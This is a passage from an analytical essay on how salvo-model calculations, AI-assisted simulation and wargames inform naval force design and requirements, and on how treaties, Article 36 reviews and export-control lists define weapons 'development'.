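An officer planning next month's convoy would enter the escorts' actual performance and calculate who wins. An official planning the next class of escort would start from the desired result, a convoy that gets through, and solve for a₃, the number of missiles each ship must stop. The answer here is at least four, which could go into a requirement. The officer and the official differ only in the question they ask and how they use the answer. Because both use the same equations, a log of the calculations might not show which of them ran it.

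Hughes developed the salvo model in the 1980s to explain tactics. In a 1992 report for a Navy centre concerned with ship structure and protection, he proposed it as a first step in ship design and procurement, but called its usefulness there his "conjecture and hope". Larger tools also combine the two uses. *BEAM* (Gallagher, Comar and Sturgeon, 2024) presents a campaign simulation for evaluating both strategies and forces. The United States is giving the simulation to NATO countries free of charge.

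The value a study varies is a clue to its purpose. Haug points out that a commander at sea cannot add staying power, the number of hits a ship can take, but can change training, the size of the force and the choice of targets. A study that varies staying power (a₁) is therefore probably about ship design. A study that varies defence (a₃) could be about design or training, because Hughes's fuller model multiplies a ship's designed defence by its crew's alertness. An escort built to stop five missiles stops four when its crew is at 80 per cent alertness, so a threshold of four could be a specification for a new ship or a training target for an old one.

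Varying one value can also hide a solution that needs no new equipment. Suppose that the original escorts, which stop only three missiles each, find the enemy first and fire before it can reply. The blockaders lose 3.5 ships, and the rest can fire six missiles at a force able to stop twelve, so the escorts win undamaged. Hughes puts great weight on scouting for this reason. A player in a wargame might well think of sending out scouts, but an analyst who varied only a₃ would never see the option.

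### Sweeping through many values

A parameter sweep repeats a calculation while changing its inputs systematically. Haug, then a US Navy lieutenant, ran one in 2004 to suggest priorities for ship design. He set up 120 combinations of values for two evenly matched forces, Blue and Red. He added chance to Hughes's equations and simulated each combination 1,000 times. He then gave Blue one extra unit of some quality and ran all the simulations again.

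Haug reports the fraction of Blue's ships lost divided by the fraction of Red's ships lost, so a lower ratio is better for Blue. This is the inverse of Hughes's ratio, though it has the same name. The ratio was 0.20 when each Blue ship could stop one more missile, 0.35 when it could survive one more hit, and 0.42 when it could fire one more missile. Knowing exactly which enemy ships were already out of action helped Blue least, with a ratio of 0.78.

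The choice between better defence and more firepower depends on the goal. With extra firepower, Blue destroyed 91 per cent of Red's ships on average. With extra defence, it destroyed 59 per cent but lost fewer of its own. These results seem to favour defence, but for a navy that had to eliminate the enemy fleet, they would favour more missiles. Haug warns against generalising beyond the small range of values he tried, and he did not include costs.

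He also found that the results depended heavily on one assumption about aiming. His main runs spread missiles at random over the enemy's ships. When he assumed instead that a ship already under fire tends to attract more fire, knowing which targets were out of action became a large advantage, because it stopped Blue from wasting missiles on them. An admiral deciding whether to buy reconnaissance drones would draw different conclusions from the two versions.

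### What AI adds

Analysts could easily run a simple model many times long before language models existed. Haug's fifteen comparisons required 1.8 million simulated battles. The slow and expensive parts were writing the scenario, turning it into code, deciding what to vary and interpreting the results. AI tools now help with all of these.

Johns Hopkins APL described the usual procedure in March 2025. An analyst writes down how different platforms might behave in a scenario, codes this into the AFSIM simulation framework, and examines the output to see which perform best. APL tested whether a language model could take over the analyst's role and called the answer "a resounding yes". Its team had a new scenario running in less than two weeks, and it expects the whole cycle to shrink from months to as little as a few days. One of the project's leaders imagined an AI comparing plans "over thousands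 of variations instead of a few". This is the developer's own account, and it gives no rate of coding errors or misread results.

The tools also let more people run such models. Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* lets "even novice users" work with detailed simulations through ordinary language. The laboratory says AI players will be able to propose moves and test them in the simulation, which amounts to an automated search for moves that work. NextGen Defense reports that APL is adapting its GenWar tools to run on classified networks with sensitive data about adversaries.

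Code that a language model writes for a simulation needs checking even when it runs without errors. In the second exchange of the convoy example, the surviving blockaders fire six missiles at two escorts that can stop eight, so the formula gives −1 ships lost. A correct program treats this as zero, but one without that rule would add a ship to the escort force, and analysts might not notice the mistake in a sweep of thousands of runs.

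Other systems analyze the results of combat simulations. In *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, Zhang and Li (2025), of the state-owned company China Electronics Technology Group, describe software they built to turn these results into written reports. They tested it on data from five versions of a scenario, with ten trials of each. The software splits the job into steps, has the language model check its own work, and uses separate tools for calculations and charts. Two of its five report types compare experiments in which some factor changes, and end with suggestions for how to configure the forces. Each report takes between one and five minutes to produce.

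Three people and three AI products scored the reports out of ten. For the two report types that compare experiments and suggest configurations, the best model averaged 8.2 and 7.9 from the human raters, against 6.6 and 6.1 without the extra steps. The method evidently produces reports that people prefer. Zhang and Li give no error rate, and one is hard to infer from the scores because accuracy counted for only 30 per cent of the total and the appearance of the page for 20 per cent. A report with 5 out of 10 for accuracy and full marks for everything else would get 8.5.

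The tables in Haug's thesis give two different results for a Blue force with both an extra ship and extra staying power. Blue loses 5 per cent of its ships and destroys 72 per cent of Red's, a ratio of about 0.07, but the table of ratios gives 0.24. The first figure would rank this combination among the best options, and the second would put it in the middle. Recalculating the ratio would reveal the discrepancy, which a summary that only copied the table would repeat. A tool that combined Haug's ratios with Hughes's would also have to invert one set, because each is the inverse of the other. Otherwise it would recommend the worst option as the best.

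### Why cheap runs make hidden assumptions worse

Hughes denies that combat models can predict battles. He cites a thesis in which Thomas Beall used simple equations to reproduce the main features of fourteen battles from the two world wars. To do so, Beall had to enter what had happened, such as which ships fired and how often they hit. Nobody has that data before a battle, and a more detailed model needs more of it. Elaborate models may rest on untested assumptions, a related weakness that critics call the "base of sand". The Dupuy Institute's *Engaging the Phalanx (part 7 of 7)* connects the name with a 1992 paper by Paul Davis.

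The convoy example contains an assumption about how the enemy aims. With a₃ = 4, the escorts win if the blockaders spread their 20 missiles evenly. If the blockaders instead fire 7, 7 and 6 missiles at three escorts and ignore the fourth, and each escort can defend only itself, all three are out of action and the blockaders win the second exchange. If both sides concentrate their fire as well as they can, the escorts win again, with one ship left. The values in the table of symbols are the same in all three cases. A reader who saw only "each escort must stop four missiles" would not know that the number depended on this assumption.

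When an analyst spends months on a model, somebody has to choose each assumption and often defend it to colleagues, but a novice who types a question into a translation tool may never learn which values the software filled in. Running the model more times removes neither these assumptions nor the model's bias. "Thousands of variations" also test only a small part of a model's range. Trying three settings for each of the salvo model's eight values takes 6,561 runs. Hughes's fuller version has more than 14 values, and trying three settings for just 14 of them would take nearly 4.8 million runs. Choosing which few thousand variations to run therefore adds another assumption, whether a person or an AI system makes the choice.

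Searching for the best option adds another bias. Suppose several ship designs are equally good, and the model's estimate of each one's chance of winning is off by a random error, typically about 10 percentage points. The best-looking of ten designs will then appear, on average, about 15 points better than it is, and the best-looking of a thousand about 32 points better. A wider search makes it more likely that the winner is the design with the largest error, so analysts should test the winner again in a different model before anyone acts on the result.

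Precise figures make these problems harder to see. The Dupuy Institute recalls that before the 1991 Gulf War, one analyst used a combat model to forecast between 1,049 and 4,136 American dead. John Mearsheimer, who compared the two armies without such a model, expected fewer than 1,000. About 150 Americans died in combat, so the model's forecast was far less accurate than its exact figures suggested.

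The break-even value of 3.6 missiles has the same fault. It assumes that each blockader fires four well-aimed missiles, but the escorts' navy can only guess at that number. If the true number is anywhere from three to five, the number each escort needs to stop changes with it. An honest summary of the sweep would therefore give a range of three to five missiles per escort, depending mostly on the enemy's firepower and aim. A range is less convenient for an official writing a specification, but it draws attention to the intelligence that would narrow it.

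## How wargames feed force design, concepts and requirements

A figure such as four missiles per escort affects a real ship only when somebody uses it in an official decision. Force design means deciding which units, platforms and weapons a military should have in future. Concept development means working out a new way of fighting, often with equipment that does not yet exist. A requirement is an official statement of a capability that new equipment must provide, often with minimum performance values. Wargames can influence all three, but much more directly in some cases than in others.

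### Three decisions about one small ship

Suppose the navy that supplies the blockaded island makes a force design decision to replace ten large escorts with thirty small ones. Its officers then develop a concept in which the small ships hide in coastal inlets with their radars off and fire when a drone reports a target. Finally, the navy sets a requirement that each ship carry a missile with a range of at least 200 kilometres.

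The navy could make any of these decisions without the others. It could buy thirty small ships and sail them beside the convoys, as it sailed the old escorts. It could try hiding its existing ships in inlets. Or it could ask for a longer-range missile simply because the enemy has bought one.

Often, though, the concept largely determines the required number. Suppose the best inlet is 180 kilometres from the blockade, the missile flies at 900 kilometres an hour, and the target can steam away at 30 knots, or about 56 kilometres an hour. The target covers another 12 kilometres before the missile reaches it, so the missile needs a range of 192 kilometres, which the navy rounds up to 200. If the players in an early game had instead hidden the ships among merchant vessels 60 kilometres from the blockade, the same calculation would give 64 kilometres. By deciding where to hide the ships, the players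 would also have chosen between two very different missiles, even if they never discussed missile range.

Real concept games can have similar effects. In spring 2022, GAO auditors watched the second of three Army games about how the service might fight after 2035. Army officials told them that such games help inform analysis of which science and technology to pursue, and help identify topics that deserve detailed modelling. Such games can therefore influence research spending years before anyone writes a requirement.

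### The American path from a gap to a programme

For 22 years, American military requirements went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). The Joint Staff used it to find gaps in military capabilities and to identify and validate joint requirements, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025).

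The small ship would have taken roughly this route. Analysts compared the convoys' tasks with the fleet's capabilities and described the gap in an initial capabilities document. A study of alternatives then weighed small ships against other solutions, such as aircraft or land-based missiles. If small ships came out best, the Navy wrote a capability development document with minimum requirements, including one for the missile's range. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of the services' vice chiefs, validated the main documents, and the programme competed for money in the annual budget.

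A wargame could contribute most easily at the start of the requirements process. GAO cites a Pentagon guidebook that describes table-top exercises in which service members work through scenarios to discover gaps, define their boundaries and discuss proposed solutions. Later documents needed numbers, which campaign analysis and engineering produce more naturally than wargames do.

On 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to abolish JCIDS within 120 days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* reports that the order returned the setting of requirements to the individual services. *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (Department of War, 2025), a version of the order dated 7 November, describes the replacement in detail. The Department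 of War is the administration's new name for the Defense Department.

Under the new system, the Oversight Council ranks the joint force's most important operational problems each year. *JCIDS Rewired* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025), a law firm's explanation of the reform, gives contested logistics, missile defence and drone swarms as examples. A new office, the Mission Engineering and Integration Activity, takes the top problems to industry, analyses possible solutions and organises experiments. It then briefs a new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board. The board can recommend starting, changing or ending programmes, and can recommend funding from a reserve that the Pentagon withholds from the services' budgets for this purpose.

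The Joint Staff's version of the system took effect on 15 January 2026. According to the Military Health System's slides on the new rules, *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, the services approve their own requirements, while the Joint Staff reviews them for duplication, compatibility with other services' equipment and relevance to the ranked problems. A regional command can also state its own need, including the standard a solution must meet, without a service sponsor.

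| Step | Under JCIDS | Since January 2026 | What a wargame could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a problem | Analysts identify a capability gap | The Oversight Council ranks operational problems | Players discover that convoys cannot get through |
| Compare solutions | The sponsor studies alternatives | The new engineering office runs analysis and experiments with industry | Players try small ships, aircraft and decoys |
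| State the need | The Oversight Council validates the main documents | The service approves its own requirement | Play reveals the conditions in which the ship must fight |
| Fund it | The programme competes in the annual budget | The budget continues, and the new board can recommend reserve money | Sponsors cite the results when they argue for money |

The November order repeatedly mentions analysis and experimentation but never wargames. It probably doesn't exclude them, because the Pentagon regards wargaming as a form of experimentation, according to GAO. A game on contested logistics could therefore be part of an official experimentation campaign, although the order puts more emphasis on prototypes and work with industry.

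The reform may also shorten the time between a wargame and funding for what it recommends. Its stated aim, according to the Military Health System slides, is to produce funded solutions to the hardest problems within a single budget cycle. If that happens, analysts will have less time to check whether a finding resulted from an AI referee's odd ruling. But the reform also asks the services to let acquisition officials trade performance for speed or lower cost. A missile range requirement that came from a game could be dropped if a contractor offers a shorter-range missile two years sooner.

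### Simulation in the Pentagon's AI strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on 9 January that contains seven priority projects. One of them, Ender's Foundry, is meant to accelerate AI-enabled simulation, together with "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops". The strategy doesn't define either term, but Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) expands them to "simulation-development" and "simulation-operations".

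On that reading, simulation results would change what the department develops, and experience with the product would improve the simulation. But the product might be a weapon, software, a set of tactics or the simulation itself, so the phrase ties simulation to development without showing that Ender's Foundry exists to develop weapons. The strategy connects another project to weapons far more directly. That project, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn "intel into weapons in hours not years".

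The connection is clearer in a less prominent instruction, in which Hegseth told every service chief and combatant commander to appoint an official responsible for the "co-evolution of AI-enabled capabilities with warfighting concepts and experimentation". For the small ships, this would mean changing the targeting software together with the plan for hiding in inlets. A game that tested the plan would then also provide evidence about what the software should do.

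The strategy also gives organisers a financial reason to use AI. The Pentagon's cost-assessment director will review the funding of exercises and experiments that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous capabilities. If the review covers wargames, some organisers may add an AI player or analyst to protect their budgets, whether or not it improves the game.

### What the British handbook allows a game to support

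The UK Ministry of Defence's Wargaming Handbook warns against taking probabilities or numerical answers from a game, which is a stricter standard of evidence than a sponsor might like. British officials who followed it could use a game to decide that hiding in inlets deserved further study, but they would need another method to get the figure of 200 kilometres.

The handbook's wartime convoy games stayed within these limits. They also dealt with an existing enemy and existing escorts, so the Royal Navy could apply the results without buying anything.

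A wargame can still influence a requirement when the number is calculated outside the game. In the small-ship example, the players' choice of hiding place raised the missile's required range from 64 kilometres to about 200 before any engineer began work. An auditor who looked only at the calculation would find distances and speeds, with no sign that the distance came from a wargame.

### The Naval War College between the wars

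Supporters of wargaming often point to the US Naval War College's games before the Second World War. Both GAO and the British handbook credit these games with helping the Navy prepare for the Pacific campaign, and GAO also links them to the victory there. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon leaders behind the 2015 revival drew parallels with the same period.

This credit is limited, because GAO doesn't trace any ship or aircraft to a particular game. Years of playing against an imaginary Japanese fleet could have helped officers fight better in 1942 even if the games hadn't changed which ships the Navy built. The United States also had much greater industrial capacity than Japan, so victory alone doesn't show how much the games contributed. The case is good evidence for using games to educate officers and rehearse a campaign, but weak evidence that games determine which weapons are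 built.

### The Marine Corps gives up its tanks

Force Design 2030, the US Marine Corps' plan to reorganise for a possible war with China, is a better test because officials have linked wargames to specific cuts. In the plan, which it published in March 2020, the Corps decided to give up its tanks and cut its cannon artillery and light attack aircraft.

Marine Corps Times' *The Marines want to get rid of their tanks. Here's why* (2020) reports that, according to the Corps, a series of wargames in 2018 and 2019 helped inform its decision to get rid of its tanks. The Corps concluded from the games that the unit that shoots first has a "decisive advantage", and that forces able to operate within range of the enemy's long-range weapons are more useful than forces that must first move quickly to positions outside that range.

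But neither lesson is about tanks. The decision to cut them also required someone to judge where Marines would fight and whether tanks could survive there. The article notes that tanks have done well in urban and high-intensity warfare, so a game set in a city might have made them look much better.

The lesson about shooting first could also have come partly from the games' combat model. Hughes's salvo equations give a large advantage to whichever side fires first, even without players. If the Marine games used a model with similar assumptions, the players may have rediscovered what its designers had built in. Analysts could check by running the same moves through a second model. They should do the same before trusting any AI adjudicator on such a question.

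The U.S. Marine Corps' *Force Design 2030 Annual Update May 2022* (2022) claims that the results of the service's wargames, analyses, experiments and exercises "underpin our investment and divestment decisions". This statement covers all four methods together, so it doesn't show how much any one of them mattered. Defense News' *Marine wargames offer a look at the future and fuel dissent* (2024) reports the more modest claim that the games were one justification for the changes.

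Critics of the reform think the decision came before the wargames. *Wargame Timeline*, published by opponents of the reform in Compass Points, describes nine or ten games that the Corps' Wargaming Division ran or supported in fiscal year 2020. These games examined parts of a force that the commandant, General David Berger, had already outlined in his planning guidance. Separate teams of experts worked out the detailed force structure without the Wargaming Division, and according to the critics, an attempt to give those teams the results of earlier games failed. The players had to sign nondisclosure agreements, and nearly all the reports were classified.

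*On Future Wars and the Marine Corps*, a War on the Rocks article that is much friendlier to Berger, is partly consistent with this. In its account, he went ahead "based on limited analysis" where he was confident, as with the tanks, and pursued what the Corps calls a campaign of learning, which includes wargames, where he was less sure. Berger had already led the Corps' work on concepts and commanded its forces in the Pacific, so he had reasons for his views besides the wargames.

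The accounts conflict less than they seem to. The games of 2018 and 2019 came before the plan and could have influenced Berger or his staff, even if the later planning teams ignored them. The games of 2020 could test or refine his design but not inspire it. On the public evidence, the Corps would probably have given up its tanks without the wargames, though perhaps later or with more opposition. The games could more easily have changed the parts of the plan that Berger was unsure about.

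A wargame that finds one weapon ineffective does not necessarily reduce weapons development overall. Compass Points complains that the Marine Corps cut existing forces to pay for future, experimental capabilities. An AI system used in a game about tanks might therefore have helped free money for a new missile by showing that the tanks were of little use.

The U.S. Marine Corps expects wargames to remain part of this work. In an article about its new wargaming centre at Quantico, Virginia, the Corps says games help produce "actionable data to inform requirements". Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the centre, projected to cost $79 million, would let them double the number of games they run.

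### Aircraft, satellites and supplies

The evidence that wargames influence new aircraft is weaker. GAO describes an Air Force series, Futures, that looks further ahead than the service's other large games and focuses more on technology. Officials said they had applied lessons from the games to technology development, but they didn't connect a game to any particular aircraft or drone. Their claim establishes some influence on research, but not that a game led to a purchase or set a performance value.

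The Space Force makes a stronger claim for its Schriever games, which began in 2001. The series investigates, among other things, the military usefulness of new space systems, and the service credits it with providing information for future requirements. This is the clearest case here of a service linking its games to equipment requirements. The Space Force also credits Schriever with influencing national policy, doctrine and the creation of new operations centres. But it has reason to present its own games favourably, and its list of benefits includes no example of a requirement that the games changed.

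A wargame can influence spending even when nobody names a weapon, as a Navy game from May 2022 shows. More than 200 people from over 40 organisations played out how to supply scattered forces during a war in the Pacific. The game was the second of three, and its designers used results from the first and from two related games by CNA. The Navy concluded that the most useful investments gave commanders flexibility, and that many of these were fairly cheap.

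That finding complicates the officials' statement to GAO that wargames don't show leaders which weapons to buy or how many. The statement is accurate about the logistics game, which produced no list of weapons to buy. But a budget official who accepts the game's conclusion will favour some proposals over others. A game can affect procurement by changing which qualities officials look for, long before they compare products.

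### Influence or justification

Pentagon officials told GAO that they find it difficult to trace a policy outcome directly to any one wargame, because games should run in series and alongside other methods. Using games this way is good research practice, but it also lets supporters credit a game with a successful decision without anyone having to take responsibility for a game's part in a bad one.

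Sponsors can also use the results however they like, including by citing only the most convenient of several games. If each of the nine games of 2020 had been equally likely, by chance alone, to support or oppose Berger's plan, the probability that at least one supported it would have been 511 in 512. A single favourable game is therefore weak evidence unless readers also know how the others came out. AI makes this problem worse because it lets a sponsor run hundreds of games cheaply and cite one.

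Other critics have found weaknesses well beyond the Marine Corps. *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), from the Washington research institute CNAS, says that many games lead to reports based on bad data and shaped by institutional and personal bias. An article in War on the Rocks, written five years after the Pentagon began reviving wargaming, says that "we still don't know if the department's wargames are working". Becca Wasser, who led CNAS's gaming lab, says in Gordon's *Pentagon needs to do better job of tracking wargames, report finds* that two people can leave the same game with different lessons, so she advises pairing a game's results with other research before using them to promote a concept or capability.

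None of this proves that a service rigged its games. Testing a plan after a commander has proposed it is normal, and useful if the commander is willing to change it. A game serves only to justify the plan when no result could have changed it. To let outsiders check for this, a sponsor could write down before play what it intends to buy and which findings would change its mind. For the small ships, the navy might commit to reconsidering the purchase if the enemy finds more than half of them in the inlets. Outsiders could later compare that record with the results and the final requirement.

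Publishing wargame reports would also help. In 2022 the Marine Corps promised to release unclassified versions of its service-level wargame reports within 90 days of each game. Such reports can show whether players found the tanks useful, but outsiders would need the planning teams' records to learn whether anyone who decided the tanks' future had read the reports.

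## What "development" means in treaties, weapons reviews and export law

Long before AI systems played wargames, lawyers were arguing about when the development of a weapon begins. Their answers differ partly because the term serves different legal purposes. Development triggers a legal review under one rule and helps determine who needs an export licence under another, while some treaties prohibit it entirely.

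In the small-ship game, the players' choice of hiding place led the navy to require a missile range of 200 kilometres. If an AI system had played the blockading fleet before any engineer began to design the missile, the game would count as part of the missile's development under some legal definitions but not others.

### "Study" and "development" in weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies at each stage of "study, development, acquisition or adoption", in the text reprinted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook. The article doesn't forbid studying or developing a weapon, but it requires the legal review to begin at the study stage.

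Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, gives the ICRC's view of how the terms listed in Article 36 correspond to the stages of making a weapon. Study covers the start of research, when a state conceives of a weapon and looks into the idea. Development is the later phase in which engineers build and test prototypes, and acquisition includes buying a finished weapon. Lawand advises states that make their own weapons to begin the review at the conception or design stage and repeat it as the technology matures. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that Article 36 is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime, which is when states do most of their wargaming and buying.

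Because the article lists "study" separately, a lawyer can argue that "development" alone doesn't include it. Interpreters of treaties normally assume that every word adds something, and "study" would add nothing if development began with the first idea. On this view, a rule that forbids only development doesn't cover studies, including many wargames.

The argument is reasonable but not decisive. Drafters often list overlapping words to close gaps, and "acquisition" and "adoption" overlap in Article 36. The article is also meant to involve lawyers early, so its drafters had a reason to mention study even if they thought some of it was already development.

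The small-ship game would probably count as study of a method of warfare, but not yet of a missile. *Keeping up with conflict*, in The Strategist, explains that the review covers how forces use their weapons as well as the weapons themselves. If the players had hidden the ships among merchant vessels, a lawyer would want to ask about the danger to the merchant crews, and could ask before the navy had spent anything on a missile.

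A review at that point would have little evidence to assess. *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (2011) examines what evidence reviewers can use. A game that produces only a required range for a missile offers almost no evidence, since lawyers also need to know how accurately the missile can tell a warship from a ferry. The United States, which runs many of the best-documented games, has not ratified the Protocol, but its military reviews weapons under its own rules.

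### Treaties that forbid states to develop a weapon

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses nearly the same verbs, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 adds testing. None of these treaties defines "develop" or lists research among the forbidden acts. They are usually read as allowing research until somebody directs it towards making a weapon, which leaves it unclear when development begins.

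Under the biological and chemical weapons treaties, whether work is allowed depends largely on its purpose rather than on a definition of "development". The Biological Weapons Convention allows agents in types and quantities that have a protective or other peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise allows work on protection against chemical weapons. A laboratory may therefore grow a pathogen to test a vaccine but not to fill a warhead, even if the first steps look the same.

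Defensive research can closely resemble weapons development. In 2001 the public learned that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to see how well it would spread them. American officials considered the project defensive and therefore lawful. Some arms-control specialists replied that the Biological Weapons Convention bans developing delivery devices whatever the motive, because its exception for protective purposes appears in the clause on agents and not in the clause on weapons and equipment. The critics' reading fits the text better, although a state will find it hard to prepare for a threat it never examines.

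A wargame raises a milder version of this problem. Suppose a red force releases a nerve agent in a port, and the blue players decide whom to evacuate and where to send protective suits. That game has a protective purpose, even though its report may reveal which attack worked best. If the same staff asked how much agent their own side would need to close the port, they would have trouble calling the game protective. They might also breach the Chemical Weapons Convention's separate ban on "any military preparations to use chemical weapons", which applies whether or not the game counts as development.

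The treaties also restrict how states may help others. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear treaty forbid a party to assist anyone "in any way" with an activity banned for parties. The Biological Weapons Convention is narrower, because its assistance clause mentions manufacturing and acquiring the weapons but not developing them.

A broad assistance clause extends the ban to more participants, but it doesn't make development start earlier. If a wargame comes too soon to be part of developing a weapon, helping to run it can't be assistance with development, though it might be assistance with another prohibited activity. For example, the nuclear treaty also prohibits its parties from possessing nuclear weapons, so a party that helped a nuclear-armed ally plan its future forces could be assisting with possession.

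The nuclear treaty is the hardest to apply to simulation. Its text bans testing but doesn't mention computer models or tests without a nuclear explosion. Supporters of the treaty can argue that "develop" covers such work when its purpose is a new warhead, since states that have stopped exploding warheads rely on simulation to design them. That argument applies to models of how a warhead behaves, but not to crisis games in which a leader decides whether to use one, because those games don't show engineers how to build a warhead.

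The small-ship game falls outside all three treaties because the missile is conventional. If the navy gave the missile a nerve-agent warhead, the range calculation would be the same, but the game would be part of planning to use a banned weapon.

### All stages before serial production

Export law has the broadest and most detailed definition of development. More than 40 states coordinate their arms export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose *Munitions List* (2022) defines development as "related to all stages prior to serial production". Its examples include design, design research, design analyses, design concepts, prototypes, pilot production and layouts.

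Several American rules define the term in the same words. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations do so in part 772, as do the separate rules for exporting military items, in eCFR's *Development, production, and related terms; Basic and applied research*. A 2024 Treasury rule on American investment in sensitive foreign technology, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Develop* (2024), uses the same list, but a company must "engage in" one of the stages to meet the definition, and the rule adds "substantive modification" after design.

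This definition clearly ends development at serial production but gives no starting point. Read literally, "all stages prior" could include the first discussion of whether a better missile is needed. The examples suggest a later start. Apart from prototypes and pilot production, nearly all of them contain the word "design" or describe something designers produce, so development seems to begin once somebody has started working out what a particular product will be like.

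On this reading, the small-ship game came just before development. The players decided where ships would hide, and their choice led to a range, but nobody had proposed a missile. If the navy had then asked analysts to compare two engines that could each carry a warhead 200 kilometres, they would have been doing design analysis. "Design research" is harder to exclude. Hughes hoped designers would use his salvo equations to vary a ship's defences and find out how many missiles it must stop. Such a study could reasonably be called design research even if no drawing of the ship exists.

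A broad definition does less harm in export law than it would in a ban, because other terms narrow what the law controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement controls technology only when it is "required" for developing or making a listed item. Its control list limits "required" technology to the part that is peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled performance or function. A statement that a missile must fly 200 kilometres would probably not qualify, because it doesn't explain how to achieve that range, although a government might keep it secret for other reasons.

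The list also exempts technology in the public domain and basic scientific research, which it defines as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". A university experiment on whether certain weapons make players more likely to start a nuclear war might qualify as basic research, but a navy's game about which ships to buy would not, because it has a practical aim.

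Even when a control applies, it usually means that the exporter needs a licence. The law can therefore cover early and doubtful cases, because an official can review each one and approve it. A company that copied the definition into a flat prohibition would ban those cases without that review.

### Scenario software has its own heading

The munitions list comes close to mentioning wargames directly. Its entry for software, ML21, has separate headings for software used to develop military equipment and for software used to model military operations. In the 2022 edition the relevant parts are:

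| Heading | Software it controls |
|---|---|
| ML21.a.1 | Software specially designed or modified for the development, production, operation or maintenance of listed equipment |
| ML21.a.3 | The same for listed software |
| ML21.b.1 | Military software specially designed for modelling, simulating or evaluating weapon systems |
| ML21.b.2 | Military software specially designed for modelling or simulating operational scenarios |
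| ML21.b.3 | Software for determining the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |

The same separation appears in the 2009 version of the European Union's *List of Defence-Related Products*, which listed the modelling of operational scenarios apart from software for developing military equipment. An older version of the US Munitions List, reproduced in ASRC Federal's *US Munitions List Category IX*, took a third approach and put software that simulates battle management and weapons effects in a category for military training. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page dates the latest amendments to December 2025. States put such changes into effect at different times, so an exporter has to check the national list in force.

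This gives some support to the view that wargames fall outside weapons development. The drafters had a very broad definition of development available and still wrote a separate heading for operational scenarios. They evidently didn't think all scenario software was development software, because the separate heading would then have been unnecessary.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because evaluating weapon systems also falls under a separate heading from development, yet engineers evaluate a missile's design in order to develop it. The EU list also places software for the "development" of programs embedded in weapons under the second heading, beside scenario modelling. The 2022 list limits ML21.b to software "other than that specified by ML21.a", which would be unnecessary unless some programs could fit both descriptions. For those programs, the development heading takes priority.

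The headings also classify software by the purpose it was built for, whereas a rule about helping to develop weapons usually concerns how someone uses it. If a navy's own wargaming software falls under ML21.b.2, its classification doesn't change when an analyst uses it to set a missile's range. A general-purpose language model falls under neither heading because it was not specially designed for military use, and this remains true even if the same analyst asks it to help design the missile.

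ML21.a.3 covers software for developing other listed software. If a military scenario simulator is on the list, a tool specially designed to write code for it is development software under export law. The product being developed is then the wargame, and no weapon need be involved. Anyone who cites export law to show that wargaming tools count as "development" should check whether the heading refers to developing a weapon or a wargame.

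If the navy commissioned its own program to simulate the blockade in the small-ship game, it would probably need a licence to send that program to an ally, under the heading for operational scenarios. That classification would not make the game part of the missile's development. But the program would be on the same munitions list as warships and explosives, so the navy could not reasonably call it harmless.

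### The Pentagon's budget categories

The US Defense Department divides its research and development money into numbered budget activities. The first three pay for basic research, applied research and advanced technology development. The fourth pays for advanced components and prototypes, the fifth for developing and demonstrating whole systems, the sixth for management support and the seventh for improving systems already in use. The department later added an eighth for software.

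A department regulation on grants, *Development* (2020) in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines development as work that systematically applies scientific and technical knowledge to designing, developing, testing or evaluating possible new products, processes or services. The work must aim "to meet specific performance requirements or objectives". Under the regulation, funding for development typically comes from activities 4 to 7, so the third activity usually falls outside the definition, even though its name includes "development".

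Under this definition, development normally starts later than it does in export law. Engineers can't work to meet a performance requirement until there is one, so a game that helps to write the requirement comes before development. Once the navy has asked for 200 kilometres, a second game that compares two proposed missiles against that figure evaluates potential new products. That game falls within the definition if the players or their software use technical knowledge systematically.

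The words "or objectives" make the line less clear. Before the first game, the navy already had the objective of getting convoys to the island. An official who wanted to include the game could say that it evaluated the small ships as a way to meet that objective. An opponent would reply that the objective has to be specific, and that "get the convoys through" describes a mission, not the performance of a product.

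A project's budget line is even weaker evidence. Activity 6 funds test ranges, laboratory upkeep and studies that support the whole research programme. A wargame could be one of those studies, so its money could come from the range of budget activities that the regulation associates with development even if the players only discussed where to hide ships. Another office could fund the identical game from its operating budget. The word "typically" in the regulation allows for such cases, so an auditor should treat the source of the money as a clue and look at what the players did.

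### The Norwegian fund and Honeywell

Norway's government pension fund has had to decide how much involvement in nuclear weapons makes a company an unacceptable investment. In 2005 its ethics council recommended excluding the American company Honeywell over its work on simulated nuclear explosions. The case is only a limited precedent for treating simulation as weapons development.

Norway's parliament had decided that the Government Pension Fund should not invest in companies that "develop and produce key components to nuclear weapons". The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation on exclusion* (2005) took this to cover more than making warheads. The council considered any form of testing crucial to the development of nuclear weapons, including simulations that the nuclear test ban treaty allows. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Exclusions from the Government Pension Fund* described the excluded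 companies as those that "develop and/or produce" such components. The "or" makes it clearer that a company can be excluded without manufacturing anything.

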